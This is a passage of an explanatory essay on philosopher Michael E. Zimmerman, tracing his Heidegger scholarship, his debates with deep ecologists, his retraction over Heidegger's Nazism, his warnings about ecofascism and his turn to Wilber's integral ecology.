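# Michael E. Zimmerman: Heidegger, Environmental Philosophy and the Singularity

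## Education, career and the ideas Zimmerman started from

Michael E. Zimmerman (born 1946) is an American philosopher who has written on Martin Heidegger, the environment and, since 2008, the Singularity, the predicted point at which intelligence far above the human level emerges, with consequences nobody can foresee. He taught at Tulane University in New Orleans for 31 years and then at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he retired in 2015. Early in his career he presented Heidegger, a German philosopher known for his critique of technology, as an ally of radical environmentalism. After 1989 he retracted much of that view and looked for a way to respect nature without giving up modernity, meaning the Western order built on science, industry, individual rights and secular government. He is not Michael J. Zimmerman of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, who writes on moral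 obligation, responsibility and value (*Are you Sure?*, UNCG, 2017).

### Education and posts

Zimmerman received his BA from Louisiana State University in 1968, and his MA and PhD from Tulane in 1972 and 1974, according to Tulane University's faculty profile, *Michael Zimmerman*. In an autobiographical essay, The Breakthrough Institute's *Love and Vinyl Chloride*, he explained why he chose philosophy. As an undergraduate he had come to associate science and engineering with a drive to control nature, which he thought had produced modern weapons and pollution as well as material abundance. He entered Tulane's doctoral programme in 1969, read European philosophers from Descartes to Marx and Nietzsche, and settled on Heidegger. His thesis was titled *The Concept of the Self in Heidegger's Being and Time*.

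The idea of authenticity drew Zimmerman to Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), it means, roughly, facing one's own mortality and taking up one's life as one's own instead of drifting along with what everybody does. Zimmerman came to treat the search for an authentic self and the healing of the split with nature as a single project. This is a large assumption, because nothing in the idea of authenticity alone obviously rules out living authentically while exploiting nature. Zimmerman later wrote that his early outlook had set authenticity and nature against materialism in a sort of zero-sum conflict.

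While working on his thesis, Zimmerman held a Fulbright fellowship at the Catholic University of Louvain and spent the year in Brussels. There he read the two volumes of Heidegger's lectures on Nietzsche, given at Freiburg in the late 1930s and early 1940s. In them Heidegger described modern science and industry as the last stage of a long Western decline into nihilism, which culminated in Nietzsche's doctrine of the will to power. By his own account, the year deeply influenced Zimmerman's ideas about modernity, the environment and progress, and his first publications took up these themes.

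He began teaching at Denison University in Ohio in 1974 and returned a year later to Tulane, where he became a full professor in 1983. University of Colorado Boulder's *CU-Boulder Center For Humanities And The Arts Has New Director* (2006) gives the fullest list of his administrative posts there. He chaired the philosophy department three times between 1989 and 2006, co-directed the environmental studies programme, and directed Asian studies and the honors programme. He also won several of the university's teaching awards, including the Sheldon Hackney Award for Excellence in Teaching. The author's note to Zimmerman's *Heidegger and Wilber on the Limitations of Spiritual Deep Ecology* adds that he was a clinical professor of psychology at Tulane's medical school. Zimmerman recalls working from October 1992 with John Mack, a Harvard psychiatrist who studied people reporting abduction by aliens,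 until Mack's death in 2004.

In March 2006 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports noted in *Zimmerman from Tulane to Colorado* that he was the second senior philosopher to leave Tulane for Boulder that year, after Graeme Forbes. At Boulder he held the Eaton Chair of Humanities and directed the Center for Humanities and the Arts, an interdisciplinary programme then nine years old. He said on arrival that he wanted closer ties between environmental studies and the humanities and social sciences, because with an issue such as global warming "science alone can't address the problem".

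According to his University of Colorado Boulder profile, *Michael E. Zimmerman*, he directed the center until 2010, then returned to teaching until he retired in 2015. By the same account, he has written more than 100 articles and taught popular courses on environmental ethics, Heidegger, Nietzsche and Buddhist philosophy. His Breakthrough Institute author page, also titled *Michael E. Zimmerman*, lists him as a senior fellow at the Institute for Cultural Evolution.

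### The books

Zimmerman wrote three books alone and a fourth with a co-author, and he edited an anthology that went through four editions.

- *Eclipse of the Self* (1981, second edition 1986) is a study of how Heidegger's concept of authenticity developed, and it grew out of the interests of the thesis.
- *Heidegger's Confrontation with Modernity* (1990) deals with Heidegger on technology, politics and art. Its guiding question, as O’Sullivan reports in *Confronting Heidegger*, is how students of Heidegger can go on asserting the value of his thought when he never unequivocally renounced National Socialism.
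- *Environmental Philosophy: From Animal Rights to Radical Ecology* (1993) is the anthology, a widely used textbook with sections on several radical schools as well as on environmental ethics.
- *Contesting Earth's Future* (1994) is a comparison of three kinds of radical environmentalism.
- *Integral Ecology* (2009), with Sean Esbjörn-Hargens, offers a framework for combining the views of what the University of Colorado Boulder, in its notice of *Integral Ecology*, puts at more than a hundred ecological schools of thought and methodologies.

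### What Heidegger asked

Heidegger (1889–1976) spent his career asking what it means for something to be. A chemist asks what a lump of ore contains, whereas Heidegger asked what allows anything to show up as ore rather than as a sacred stone or a nuisance in a field. He thought that philosophers since Plato had studied beings (stones, animals, people) but neglected being itself, the way such things come to make sense as what they are.

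In *From Deep Ecology to Integral Ecology*, a retrospective on four decades in the field, Zimmerman (2014) sets out the reading of Heidegger on which his own arguments rest. On this reading, human beings are the site where things reveal themselves as intelligible, and things need people in order to "be" only in that sense. Heidegger compares this site to a forest **clearing**, an openness, held by human existence, in which things can appear as what they are. A deer that steps into a clearing already exists, but without the clearing nobody would see it.

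Zimmerman distinguishes Heidegger's view from two more familiar positions: subjective idealism, which says that the mind produces the world, and naive realism, which says that the world presents itself just as it is and that the human mind contributes nothing. Heidegger held that things were there all along, but that they show up only in part, and only where there is someone able to take them as something. He also thought that people encounter the things themselves, so far as those things reveal themselves, rather than inner pictures of them.

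Heidegger could accept the obvious objection that dinosaurs existed without anybody to notice them. As Zimmerman explains, the disclosure of earlier life depends on people, including the disclosure that it came before them. The dinosaurs lived, but it took people to bring them to light as dinosaurs, with a date and a place in the history of life. He makes the same point by noting that humans are the only species known to have launched satellites, and that without humans there would be no science of ecology and no one to complain when one species consumes too much.

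How much this proves depends on how strongly the word "be" is read. On a modest reading, the claim is close to a truism, since understanding the world requires someone who understands it. On a strong reading, the being of nature depends on people, which would alarm many environmentalists. Zimmerman's reading is between these two, and the ambiguity later caused him trouble with his allies.

Heidegger thought **finitude**, the condition of being mortal and limited, was essential to human understanding. People always encounter things from a particular place and time, with particular concerns, so they never see the whole of anything. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger also argues that the awareness that life will end makes a person's choices matter as their own. Zimmerman extends the idea of finitude to include dependence on the natural world, which he thinks people have forgotten when they regard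 themselves as nature's masters.

### Technology and letting be

The way things show up in the clearing changes over time. Zimmerman gives the example of the Middle Ages, when people regarded the Earth as a mother and many saw mining as a violation of her body. Heidegger thought that in the modern age everything, including people, shows up as raw material to be ordered and used. He called this the **technological understanding of being**.

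Heidegger illustrated the idea with the Rhine. A ferryman, a poet and an angler each encounter a river as something different. Once engineers have built a hydroelectric plant on it, the river can appear as a supplier of water pressure, one part of a system that stores what it needs to make electricity and delivers power on demand. Heidegger worried less about the dam than about the possibility that people would come to see the power supply as what the river really *is*, and everything else about it as sentiment. Even the scenery can be treated as a resource for the tourist trade. "Technology" in this sense is a way of understanding being rather than a collection of machines, and someone could have that understanding without owning a machine.

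Zimmerman writes that the modern humanist treats nature as "nothing but a planetary filling station for human projects". He reports Heidegger's view that the world wars had turned people, too, into commodities used to increase power for its own sake. Heidegger thought the real desolation, worse than the damage to forests and rivers, was that people had become so closed to other ways of encountering things that they now appeared, even to themselves, as clever animals handling objects.

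There are two claims here. The first describes how a river looks to an industrial planner, which a reader can check against experience. The second, from the Nietzsche lectures, is that the whole of Western history has been a decline from a noble beginning to this point. The second claim needs far more evidence than the first, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second, which is roughly the position Zimmerman eventually reached.

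Heidegger's alternative is **letting be** (*Gelassenheit*), an attitude that allows things to show themselves without being forced to serve a purpose. Zimmerman explains that the human capacity to disclose things brings both opportunities to use them and responsibilities to care for them. A person who lets a river be may still drink from it and fish in it, but does not take its usefulness for the whole truth about it. The idea has an obvious practical weakness, because an attitude does not determine how much water a town council may take from the river.

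### What deep ecologists claimed

Letting be nonetheless became a slogan of **deep ecology**, a movement named by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess in a 1973 essay that contrasted it with "shallow" ecology, meaning ordinary conservation or reform environmentalism. Reformers wanted to curb pollution and save endangered species, and in the United States they had won major laws on clean air and clean water by 1972. But they remained committed to economic growth and a rising standard of living, and they argued for protecting nature largely for the sake of human welfare. Deep ecologists thought this left untouched the root of the problem, which they said was anthropocentrism, the view that only humans matter for their own sake and everything else matters as a means.

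Zimmerman told the Context Institute in 1989 that the deep ecology movement was based on two principles. The first combines the scientific finding that all living systems on Earth are interrelated with the conclusion that a human-centred outlook is a mistake. The second is Naess's idea of self-realization. People ordinarily identify with their egos and immediate families, and Naess wanted them to identify with animals, trees and eventually the whole ecosphere as well. Zimmerman said that someone who did this would not wreck a forest, even without a rule against it, "just as you wouldn't cut off your own finger".

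Neither principle is secure as it stands. The fact that living things are interrelated doesn't by itself show that they have value of their own, since a parasite and its host are interrelated too. As for self-realization, if the reason to spare the forest is that it is part of me, that reason still looks like self-interest.

Naess and the Californian philosopher George Sessions drew up an eight-point platform in 1984. Naess explained that people could arrive at it from many different ultimate premises, such as Buddhist, Christian or Spinozist ones, and then derive general norms and particular decisions from it. This left room for a philosopher such as Zimmerman to offer Heidegger's thought as another foundation.

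Other radical thinkers believed deep ecologists had blamed the wrong thing. Many ecofeminists blamed the rule of men rather than of humans in general. The social ecologist Murray Bookchin blamed hierarchy and authoritarianism, which he thought harmed people and nature by the same mechanism. Deep ecologists reasonably replied to both that one can imagine a society of perfect equals that still uses nature as a mere instrument.

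Heidegger and the deep ecologists both opposed anthropocentrism, but Heidegger gave humans a role that no other animal could fill. Most deep ecologists instead accepted what they called biocentric egalitarianism, the view that no member of the biosphere has greater standing than any other, so that a termite counts as much as a deer or a person.

### Three questions

Zimmerman's first question was whether Heidegger could help environmentalism at all. From 1975 he argued in print that Heidegger's thought was relevant to it, but by 1993, in *Rethinking the Heidegger-Deep Ecology Relationship*, he was arguing that Heidegger and deep ecology were in many ways incompatible.

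That reversal also made it urgent to ask whether modernity can be corrected without being rejected. Zimmerman objected to the modern treatment of nature, but he supported the civil rights movement and the aims of the American and French Revolutions, which are also modern. Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Professor Michael E. Zimmerman*, gives the problem in his own words as how to "retain what is noble about modernity", including its political, scientific and religious freedoms, while correcting its faults.

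Zimmerman's 2008 essay "The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?" addresses the last question, what to make of plans to replace humanity with posthumans, artificial successors of far greater intelligence and power. The question follows naturally from the ideas he started with. If things can appear as what they are only in a clearing that mortal, limited beings hold open, it matters a good deal whether a successor without those limits could hold it open too.

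## Heidegger as an ally of environmentalism, and why Zimmerman changed his mind

### The early case

Zimmerman's "Heidegger on Nihilism and Technique" (1975) was his first published argument that Heidegger mattered to environmentalism. In February 1976 he presented Heidegger's critique of industrial civilization in a paper, "Technological Culture and the End of Philosophy", at an American Philosophical Association meeting in Berkeley. Zimmerman recalls that a man in the audience objected that value is an assessment human beings make, not a quality of things. Zimmerman did his best to reply, and soon discovered that the philosopher Holmes Rolston III had already written a much better defence of value in nature.

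Heidegger does have an answer to the man in Berkeley. The objection assumes that the world consists of neutral stuff that people then value, but Heidegger holds that people don't ordinarily encounter things that way. A walker who comes across an old oak admires it without first seeing it as so many cubic metres of wood. Seeing only the cubic metres takes training, such as a timber merchant's. So "neutral stuff" is just one of the ways things can appear to us, and we have no special reason to treat it as what is really there. This is probably the best argument for the early position, because it shifts the burden of proof to whoever thinks nature is worthless until somebody wants it.

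"Toward a Heideggerian Ethos for Radical Environmentalism" (1983) is the main statement of the position. Zimmerman starts from the radicals' complaint that reformers cannot halt the destruction of the biosphere while they still reason from human interests. Following Heidegger, he argues that giving rights to animals, trees and rivers would stay within the humanism it was supposed to replace. In his view, the doctrine of the rights of man helped to justify the exploitation of everything else, and extending it to the rest of nature still takes the human rights-holder as the model. He argues that people need a new ethos in which things show themselves as important in their own right. Heidegger called it the "fourfold" of earth and sky, gods and mortals, which means roughly a life lived with attention to the ground, the weather, the sacred and one's own death.

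Humanists thought it reckless to trade human rights for an obligation to let beings be. Some radical environmentalists had the opposite worry, that Heidegger was still a humanist because he gave so much importance to the human ability to speak. Zimmerman replied to the radicals that without language there is no culture, and without culture there is no human experience of nature. The humanists' objection is harder to answer, because a right limits what a government may do to a person and an obligation to let beings be does not.

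Zimmerman still needed a link between care for nature and authenticity. He had already suggested one in *Marx and Heidegger on the Technological Domination of Nature* (1979), where he wrote that for Marx people fulfil themselves by creating a world, whereas for Heidegger they become authentic by letting things be what they can be. *Eclipse of the Self* (1981) follows this idea through Heidegger's career. In *Being and Time*, authenticity looks much like an act of will, but in the later writings it means giving up the will to master things. The link holds only if the later version is right, because then someone who treats the whole world as raw material has misunderstood what it is to be human.

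In three essays in the 1980s, Zimmerman applied the same critique to the nuclear arms race, which he interpreted as a suicidal quest for power by the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that their human-centred worldviews had much in common despite their political differences. This interpretation has some merit, but it makes the difference between a democracy and a one-party state look minor, which perhaps should have worried him sooner.

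### The dispute at Silverton

George Sessions had introduced himself to Zimmerman after the Berkeley talk, and the two kept talking for three decades. Their best-known argument took place in August 1981 at "Heidegger in the Mountains", a symposium Dolores LaChapelle hosted in Silverton, a small town in the Colorado mountains. LaChapelle was a climber and powder skier who had read Heidegger for her book *Earth Wisdom* (1978). The sociologist Bill Devall, who later co-wrote *Deep Ecology* (1985) with Sessions, also took part.

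Sessions wanted philosophers to work from the "outside in", starting with nature, which he thought was valuable in itself and had produced valuable humans only very late in its history. He associated Kant and his successors with working from the "inside out", which means starting with the human mind and asking how it shapes what people call nature. Sessions thought Heidegger worked from the inside out and was therefore anthropocentric. Zimmerman replied that Heidegger did neither. On his reading, humans hold open the clearing in which things appear, but they don't make or own those things.

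Given this reply, Heidegger isn't guilty of anthropocentrism if the term means that only humans matter for their own sake. Zimmerman later added an argument that challenges deep ecologists. White-tailed deer would take over the whole planet if conditions allowed, so if humans are just one species among others, what is wrong with humans doing the same? Someone might say that it is imprudent, or that it fails to respect other forms of life, but only humans can give either answer. A deep ecologist who condemns human expansion therefore relies on a capacity that deer don't have.

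The reply still gives humans a special role. Avery (2004), in *The Misbegotten Child of Deep Ecology*, accepts the label that Zimmerman tried to refuse and calls Heidegger's view "deep anthropocentrism". Only humans ask what it is for something to be, so any account of nature, including the deep ecologists' own, depends on them. Avery borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between who asks the questions and whose interests count in the answers, so the answers need not favour humans just because humans ask the questions. That seems right, and it is a better response to Sessions than denying the charge of anthropocentrism outright.

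It would not have satisfied a thoroughgoing realist. In *Heidegger, Postmodern Theory and Deep Ecology*, Naess (1997) responded to a later chapter by Zimmerman that compared him with Heidegger. He insisted that people have direct access to reality in spontaneous experience, and that what they meet there is not mere appearance. Heidegger also thought that people encounter things themselves, so the two views may be closer than they look, but Naess made his claim without relying on Heidegger's idea of a clearing.

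Zimmerman (2008), in *Heidegger in the Mountains*, admits that he and Sessions never settled their disagreement, and adds that Naess would have traced it to first principles rather than to the practical platform that deep ecologists later shared. LaChapelle needed no persuading. She held that a great powder skier lets the mountain be, neither imposing her will on the slope nor going limp. This illustrates the attitude well, but it is an easy case because nobody else had a competing claim on the snow.

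### Farias and Bookchin

Zimmerman dates his change of mind to 1989, when Victor Farias's *Heidegger and Nazism* appeared in English. The French edition had started the controversy two years earlier. Farias argued that Heidegger's decision to join the Nazi Party in 1933 reflected anti-modern and anti-democratic attitudes visible in Heidegger's thinking, whereas a sympathetic reader could put it down to bad political judgement.

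The accusation wasn't new. As O'Sullivan points out, some of Heidegger's own students had noted disturbing consistencies between his philosophy and National Socialism, and Joachim Fest had written about his complicity in 1970. Zimmerman himself had given the subject a chapter of *Eclipse of the Self* two years before he recommended Heidegger to radical environmentalists, so learning that Heidegger had been a Nazi can't fully explain his change of mind. Zimmerman explains that, because he cared about civil rights, he had played down how hostile Heidegger was to democracy. The new evidence about the extent and duration of Heidegger's involvement forced Zimmerman to make his own views about modernity consistent.

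Deep ecology had meanwhile run into political trouble of its own. In a 1987 interview, Dave Foreman of the activist group Earth First! told Devall that nature should "take its course" among the starving in Ethiopia, and by Zimmerman's account Devall tacitly agreed. The same year another Earth First! member, Christopher Manes, writing as "Miss Ann Thropy", welcomed AIDS as a possible relief for endangered wildlife. Murray Bookchin responded by furiously attacking the whole movement at a gathering of Greens, calling it "a black hole of half-digested, ill-formed, and half-baked ideas".

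Zimmerman found the attack intemperate and exaggerated, and a few vicious remarks are indeed weak evidence about a whole movement. Bookchin's better point was that deep ecologists' ideas were too vague to rule such remarks out. Zimmerman also agreed with Bookchin that they should learn how National Socialists had used the love of nature. A former Nazi was therefore a dangerous choice of philosophical forerunner for the movement.

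### *Heidegger's Confrontation with Modernity*

In *Heidegger's Confrontation with Modernity*, Zimmerman (1990) looked for the connection between Heidegger's philosophy and his politics in his concern with work and production. Most commentators had explained Heidegger's view of technology by comparing his texts with one another. Zimmerman instead treated him as a participant in a German conversation that had begun before he joined it. Many of the other participants belonged to what the historian Jeffrey Herf called "reactionary modernism". Its adherents rejected Enlightenment reason and liberal politics but wanted to keep machines, as long as they served a specifically German spirit of self-sacrifice.

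Against that background, even *Being and Time* looks less neutral. Heidegger presents his account of everyday conformity as a description of human existence at any time. Zimmerman thinks it is also a hostile portrait of life in the industrial city, and that Heidegger never made clear which he meant. O'Sullivan wishes Zimmerman had pressed this point harder, and cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw Heidegger as a typical "conservative revolutionary", someone who makes everything appear to change so that everything can stay the same.

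The most important influence was Ernst Jünger, a decorated veteran of the First World War who had written about combat as something men do for its own sake. Jünger held that a hidden power, akin to Nietzsche's will to power, was transforming the Earth through industry. He called its present form the *Gestalt* (roughly, the stamp or overall pattern) of the worker. His ideal was a steely worker-soldier, ready to surrender to this power in the factory and on the battlefield. From 1934 to 1944 Heidegger developed his own view of technology while engaging constantly with these writings. He shared Jünger's contempt for Marxism and bourgeois life, and also favored a new elite in an authoritarian community. But he rejected the internationalism of a world factory, and he thought Jünger remained trapped within Nietzsche's metaphysics and mistook a symptom of the age for its cause.

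Heidegger traced the cause to the Greek philosophers, who he thought had taken the making of things as their model for what it is to be anything at all. Zimmerman calls this "productionist metaphysics". A potter, for example, has the form of a jar in mind and imposes it on clay to make a finished object that stands ready for use. Once people think that to be is to have been produced, they are likely to see a forest as material for the next product, and eventually they see the whole world as a stockpile. On this account, the way of thinking that led to power stations was already in place in ancient Athens.

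Heidegger looked for the cure in Greek art, and specifically in *techne*. The Greeks used this word for both art and craft, and Heidegger took it to mean bringing something to light without forcing it. He first presented his lecture "The Origin of the Work of Art" in 1935, soon after Hitler spoke at Nuremberg on art and politics. Zimmerman compares the two men's views. Both took Greek art as the model for a renewed Germany and thought that great art could found a political community. But Hitler wanted monuments to a Reich that would last a thousand years, whereas Heidegger thought that genuine art had to reveal how fragile and mortal human life is.

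Heidegger's politics follow largely from how far back he traces this history. If industrial society is the last stage of a decline that began with the Greeks, then no election or factory law can address the cause, and democracy, socialism and capitalism are all symptoms. Only a completely new beginning would help. In 1933 the Nazis promised one, and Heidegger hoped to be the movement's spiritual leader. Zimmerman concludes that it was "no accident" that Heidegger could fit his thought to National Socialism so easily. He also finds that Heidegger came to criticize Nazi ideologues on philosophical grounds. Heidegger thought their biological racism, which treated humans as clever animals struggling for survival, made them one more product of modernity.

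An idea's disreputable origins don't refute it, and Zimmerman doesn't say they do, but the comparison with Jünger weakens Heidegger's claim that a single hidden process runs through all of Western history. Jünger and Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, had told the same type of story with different hidden forces, so Heidegger's version looks less like a discovery and more like an example of a genre. The comparison doesn't affect his description of how a river looks to a power company.

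Borgmann (1992), in *Review of Heidegger's Confrontation with Modernity*, heard "two voices" in the book, one clear and generous in explaining Heidegger and the other bitterly critical. Zimmerman still wanted to keep some of Heidegger's ideas. He argued that if the technological way of life has no rational foundation, it isn't inevitable, and he thought feminists and deep ecologists could learn from letting be and from Heidegger's stress on finitude. O’Sullivan admired the book but complained that Zimmerman had followed Heidegger in classing Marxism as productionist metaphysics, although Marx's account of production is more complicated than that. O’Sullivan also suspected that Heidegger couldn't account for social institutions, because Heidegger nearly always treated the social world as a threat to the individual. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base environmental policy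 on Heidegger's work.

### The retraction and the warning about ecofascism

In *Rethinking the Heidegger-Deep Ecology Relationship* (1993), Zimmerman withdrew his earlier reading. His argument rests on two disagreements between Heidegger and deep ecologists. First, Heidegger saw Western history as decline, while deep ecologists, Zimmerman wrote, generally support a "progressive" idea of human evolution despite their complaints about technology. Second, deep ecologists regard humans as one product of evolution among many, while Heidegger denied that anyone could properly define humans as animals.

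Zimmerman acknowledged that he felt he had exposed deep ecology to the charge of fascist potential by presenting Heidegger as its forerunner. He rejected the reasoning behind that charge, which he called a "logic of contamination", but he thought that proving Heidegger and deep ecology incompatible might ease the suspicion. His retraction was therefore partly an attempt to protect deep ecology, and its argument about progress is somewhat strained. Avery objects that deep ecologists are too varied for that argument, since some want to go back to the Neolithic. The objection is supported by Zimmerman's own 2014 retrospective, where he says that a number of deep ecologists shared Heidegger's view of Western civilization as little more than decline. Human nature is a much more solid point of disagreement, and essentially the one that he and Sessions had failed to settle at Silverton.

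In "The Threat of Ecofascism" (1995), Zimmerman defined ecofascists as people who not only strongly wish to protect nature but also portray ecological damage as a threat to a people's racial integrity and demand an authoritarian society built on martial values (passage quoted in Griswold, 2020, *You Really Love Nature. Does That Make You an Ecofascist?*). This definition excludes nearly everyone whom American opponents of environmental regulation were calling ecofascists.

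In *Ecofascism*, Zimmerman (2004) argues effectively for vigilance by describing a German conservationist's ideas before revealing his politics. Walter Schoenichen believed that species have worth in themselves, wanted something like environmental impact statements, and proposed, as Naess later did, to divide the land into urban, mixed and wild zones. Zimmerman then gives the title of one of Schoenichen's books, *Nature Protection in the Third Reich* (1934). Schoenichen praised Hitler for rooting the German people in "blood and soil" and thought that only an authoritarian state could plan land use properly.

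Zimmerman's other main example, the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott, had no connection to Nazism. In an early essay, Callicott argued that the moral worth of individuals, including humans, depends on their relation to the ecological community as a whole. He even proposed misanthropy as a measure of how far environmentalists had given up human-centred thinking. He later disowned these conclusions as monstrous and came to hold that human rights override duties to the land. Zimmerman concludes that intelligent people can argue themselves into something like ecofascism without noticing. He warns against two temptations, a romantic return to the tribe and the belief that a powerful central government is best placed to protect nature.

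Zimmerman thought ecofascism unlikely in the United States any time soon, and he considered some deep ecologists politically naive rather than fascist. Historians disagree about how green the Nazis were, since the regime was rearming while it passed its nature laws. In a later reference entry, *Ecofascism*, Zimmerman writes that no regime has yet made protecting nature its major goal.

### Can the critique be separated from the politics?

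The central question in this dispute is whether one can accept Heidegger's critique of technology without his politics. Zimmerman thought part of the critique could be saved. He rejected the view that Heidegger's thought is little more than an apology for fascism, and he traced the political trouble to two elements in it. One was the story of decline. The other was Heidegger's belief that the German language had a unique bond with ancient Greek, which made Germans a sort of chosen people without any appeal to biology.

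Avery has the best defence of a green Heidegger. He argues that Heidegger opposed the assumptions behind modern humanism, not humane treatment or emancipation. In the "Letter on Humanism", Heidegger complained that humanists do not set the humanity of human beings high enough. Avery also uses Heidegger's view of human nature to defend him. Far-right thinkers have often argued that aggression is natural and justified because humans are animals and animals struggle for survival. Someone who denies that humans are basically animals rejects the first premise of that argument, while a deep ecologist who puts humans on a level with every other species does not reject it.

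It is a clever defence, but Heidegger's own life counts against it. He held this exalted view of humanity and still supported the Nazis, because a people can claim a special destiny through its language as well as its blood. Herbert Marcuse's career is better evidence that Heidegger's critique can be separated from his politics. Marcuse studied with Heidegger and used his critique on behalf of the left in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). Zimmerman also finds no far-right ideology in Schoenichen's 1954 book on nature protection, so Schoenichen may be another case. These examples suggest that the description of nature as raw material can be kept without the politics. The story of decline is harder to separate from the politics, because it implies that ordinary reform is pointless, and that is what made a revolution look attractive in 1933.

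The publication of Heidegger's private *Black Notebooks*, beginning in 2014, made it harder to separate his philosophy from his politics. The New York Review of Books reported that they show a far more pronounced anti-Semitism than readers had expected. They also show that he soured on the Nazi movement after 1934 because he felt it had given in to technology like everything else in the modern age. If so, his critique of technology gave him a reason to be disappointed in the Nazis but not to condemn what they did to people. *National Socialism, World Jewry, and the History of Being*, in the Jewish Review of Books, says that detaching his thought from his politics was never entirely plausible. His anti-Semitism matters to the critique because he had associated the rootlessness he blamed on modernity with "cosmopolitan Judaism", as O'Sullivan noted in his review of Zimmerman's book.

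Zimmerman doesn't discuss the notebooks in his 2014 retrospective or in his 2020 interview with Griswold. But in the retrospective he judges Heidegger more harshly than he did in the 1993 abstract, writing that Heidegger's talk of "letting things be" was bound up with his favourable attitude towards his own version of National Socialism. This is hard to reconcile with *Eclipse of the Self*, where letting be marks a move away from the wilfulness of Heidegger's earlier philosophy. Yet Zimmerman still uses the clearing and letting be in the retrospective to explain what humans owe to the rest of nature. He spoke to Griswold mainly about his own generation. In the sixties, he said, "attacking modernity seemed like a great idea", and few non-specialists knew that environmentalism and genocide had a shared history.

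## Correcting modernity without rejecting it: from radical ecology to integral ecology

After breaking with Heidegger, Zimmerman still had to find a way to keep what was good in modernity while ending its treatment of nature as mere material. Looking back in 2014, he described that treatment by adapting a line of Marx's: "All that is natural becomes a commodity." But modernity also includes the science of ecology and the civil liberties that let people criticize a government for ruining a river.

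In *On Reconciling Progressivism and Environmentalism*, an early version of which he presented in 1996, Zimmerman uses an industrial accident to show why the problem was hard. In October 1995 a railway tank car imploded in Bogalusa, Louisiana, and released a poisonous chemical from a local plant. Officials evacuated thousands of people, and several black leaders accused them of evacuating the white neighbourhoods first. Socialists would want such a plant publicly owned, while free-market liberals would want the government to distort the market less. Radical environmentalists reply that a new owner would still regard nature as a resource. Yet Zimmerman supposes that many of the town's leaders, black and white, had once welcomed the plant because it promised better living conditions, and a critique of modernity that ignores this has little to offer them.

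Zimmerman borrows the philosopher Robert Pippin's question of why modern Europeans concluded that most human misery comes from scarcity, and that technology can end scarcity. People in earlier times thought misery also had other causes that were harder to remove.

### Three radical schools

For the anthology *Environmental Philosophy* (1993), Zimmerman recruited section editors who knew their fields well. Callicott edited the section on environmental ethics, Sessions the one on deep ecology, Karen J. Warren the one on ecofeminism and John Clark the one on social ecology. Zimmerman says no similar anthology had previously given sections to all three radical schools: deep ecology, ecofeminism and social ecology. The fourth edition dropped the deep ecology section because he wanted to add one on Continental philosophy and the publisher wouldn't allow a longer book.

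*Contesting Earth's Future* (1994) brings the three schools into debate with one another and with postmodern theory. A Dutch review, *Recensie van Contesting Earth's Future* (1997), praised its unusually constructive tone and cited as an example the question of how deep ecologists can answer ecofeminists who accuse them of not accepting finitude. The question is a good one, because someone who expands the self to include the whole ecosphere may be looking for a self that doesn't die.

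The 1996 essay shows what Zimmerman thought each school could contribute, partly through the answers he gives Pippin on their behalf. Naess, he suggests, would say that much suffering comes from craving, above all the craving to go on existing, so no quantity of goods will end it. Ecofeminists such as Susan Griffin would say that early modern men saw reason as male and immortal and the body as female and mortal, and that they tried to conquer nature partly to deny death. Warren, also an ecofeminist, argues that men justified ruling women by calling them less rational, and that elites have used the same excuse to rule nature and poor or non-white people. Her argument helps explain why toxic waste ends up in these people's neighbourhoods, in places like Bogalusa. From Bookchin, Zimmerman takes the idea that human history continues a development already under way in nature, so human freedom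 needn't conflict with nature.

Zimmerman found faults in all of them. He noticed that some deep ecologists were hostile to modernity, and that Sessions and Devall took little interest in ecofeminists or in critics from poorer countries. He worried that people who regard nature as divine, as some ecofeminists do, could be drawn towards reactionary politics. He thought Bookchin made the opposite mistake by dismissing any talk of the sacred as regression, even though Aristotle and Hegel, the philosophers Bookchin relied on most, had both made room for the divine.

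Postmodern theorists added that people always encounter nature through human concepts and purposes, which has practical consequences. The conservation biologist Michael Soulé warned that environmentalists who defend only pristine nature are helping developers, because there is no pristine nature left. But if truth is only the perspective of whoever has power, nobody has a reason to believe an ecologist over a chemical company. Zimmerman prefers a restrained version, in which every claim about nature reflects some interest but some claims are better founded than others. He applies this to his own side too. As a student in the late 1960s, he had believed leading environmentalists whose predictions implied that the planet would be uninhabitable by the 1990s.

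He concluded that no single school could represent people's many perspectives on nature. Environmentalists would have to argue with everyone else over nature's status, and the book's title refers to this contest.

### What Wilber offered

This left Zimmerman with several partial truths to combine. He found a way to do so in the work of Ken Wilber, an American philosopher he had been reading since the early 1980s. Wilber had read *Eclipse of the Self*, and the two corresponded for years before they met in 1998. Schroll points out in *Review/Essay on Integral Ecology* that Zimmerman was applying Wilber's ideas to the ecological crisis by 1991, four years before Wilber did so in *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*.

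Wilber's **integral theory** is a scheme for combining perspectives. It sorts them by inner or outer aspect, by individual or group, and by level of development. Zimmerman first took an interest in the levels. Wilber holds that cultures have developed from tribal to traditional (agrarian and religious), then to modern and postmodern, with an integral stage to follow. Each stage brings real gains but also has its own pathology. Modern people had to *differentiate* themselves from nature and religious authority to have science and individual rights. But they went further than they needed to and *dissociated* themselves from both, coming to see God as a superstition and nature as raw material.

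For Zimmerman's purposes, Wilber's account was a great improvement on Heidegger's. If the exploitation of nature comes from a wrong turn in modernity's development, and not from a decline that began with the Greeks, people can correct it and keep the rest of modernity. Wilber also thought the parties were hostile to each other because people disparage the stage they are leaving to make leaving easier. Healthy development means keeping what was good in the earlier stage.

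Zimmerman didn't accept all of Wilber's account. He thought Wilber had been uncharitable to deep ecologists and ecofeminists, portraying nearly all of them as naive and regressive. Wilber also believes that a divine spirit draws the cosmos towards higher consciousness, an idea that matters more in Zimmerman's later work on the Singularity than in this diagnosis of modernity.

The weak point is the advice to keep modernity's gains and drop its pathologies, because someone has to decide which are which. Ivakhiv (2011), in *Integral Ecology – week 3 (part 2)*, written for an online reading group on *Integral Ecology*, asks which forms of collective identity (tribe, nation, religion, class) people ought to carry forward and which they may reject. Wilber's scheme doesn't settle such questions, and Zimmerman could answer them only because he already valued civil rights and disliked clear-cutting.

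### The frog, the pond and the smokestack

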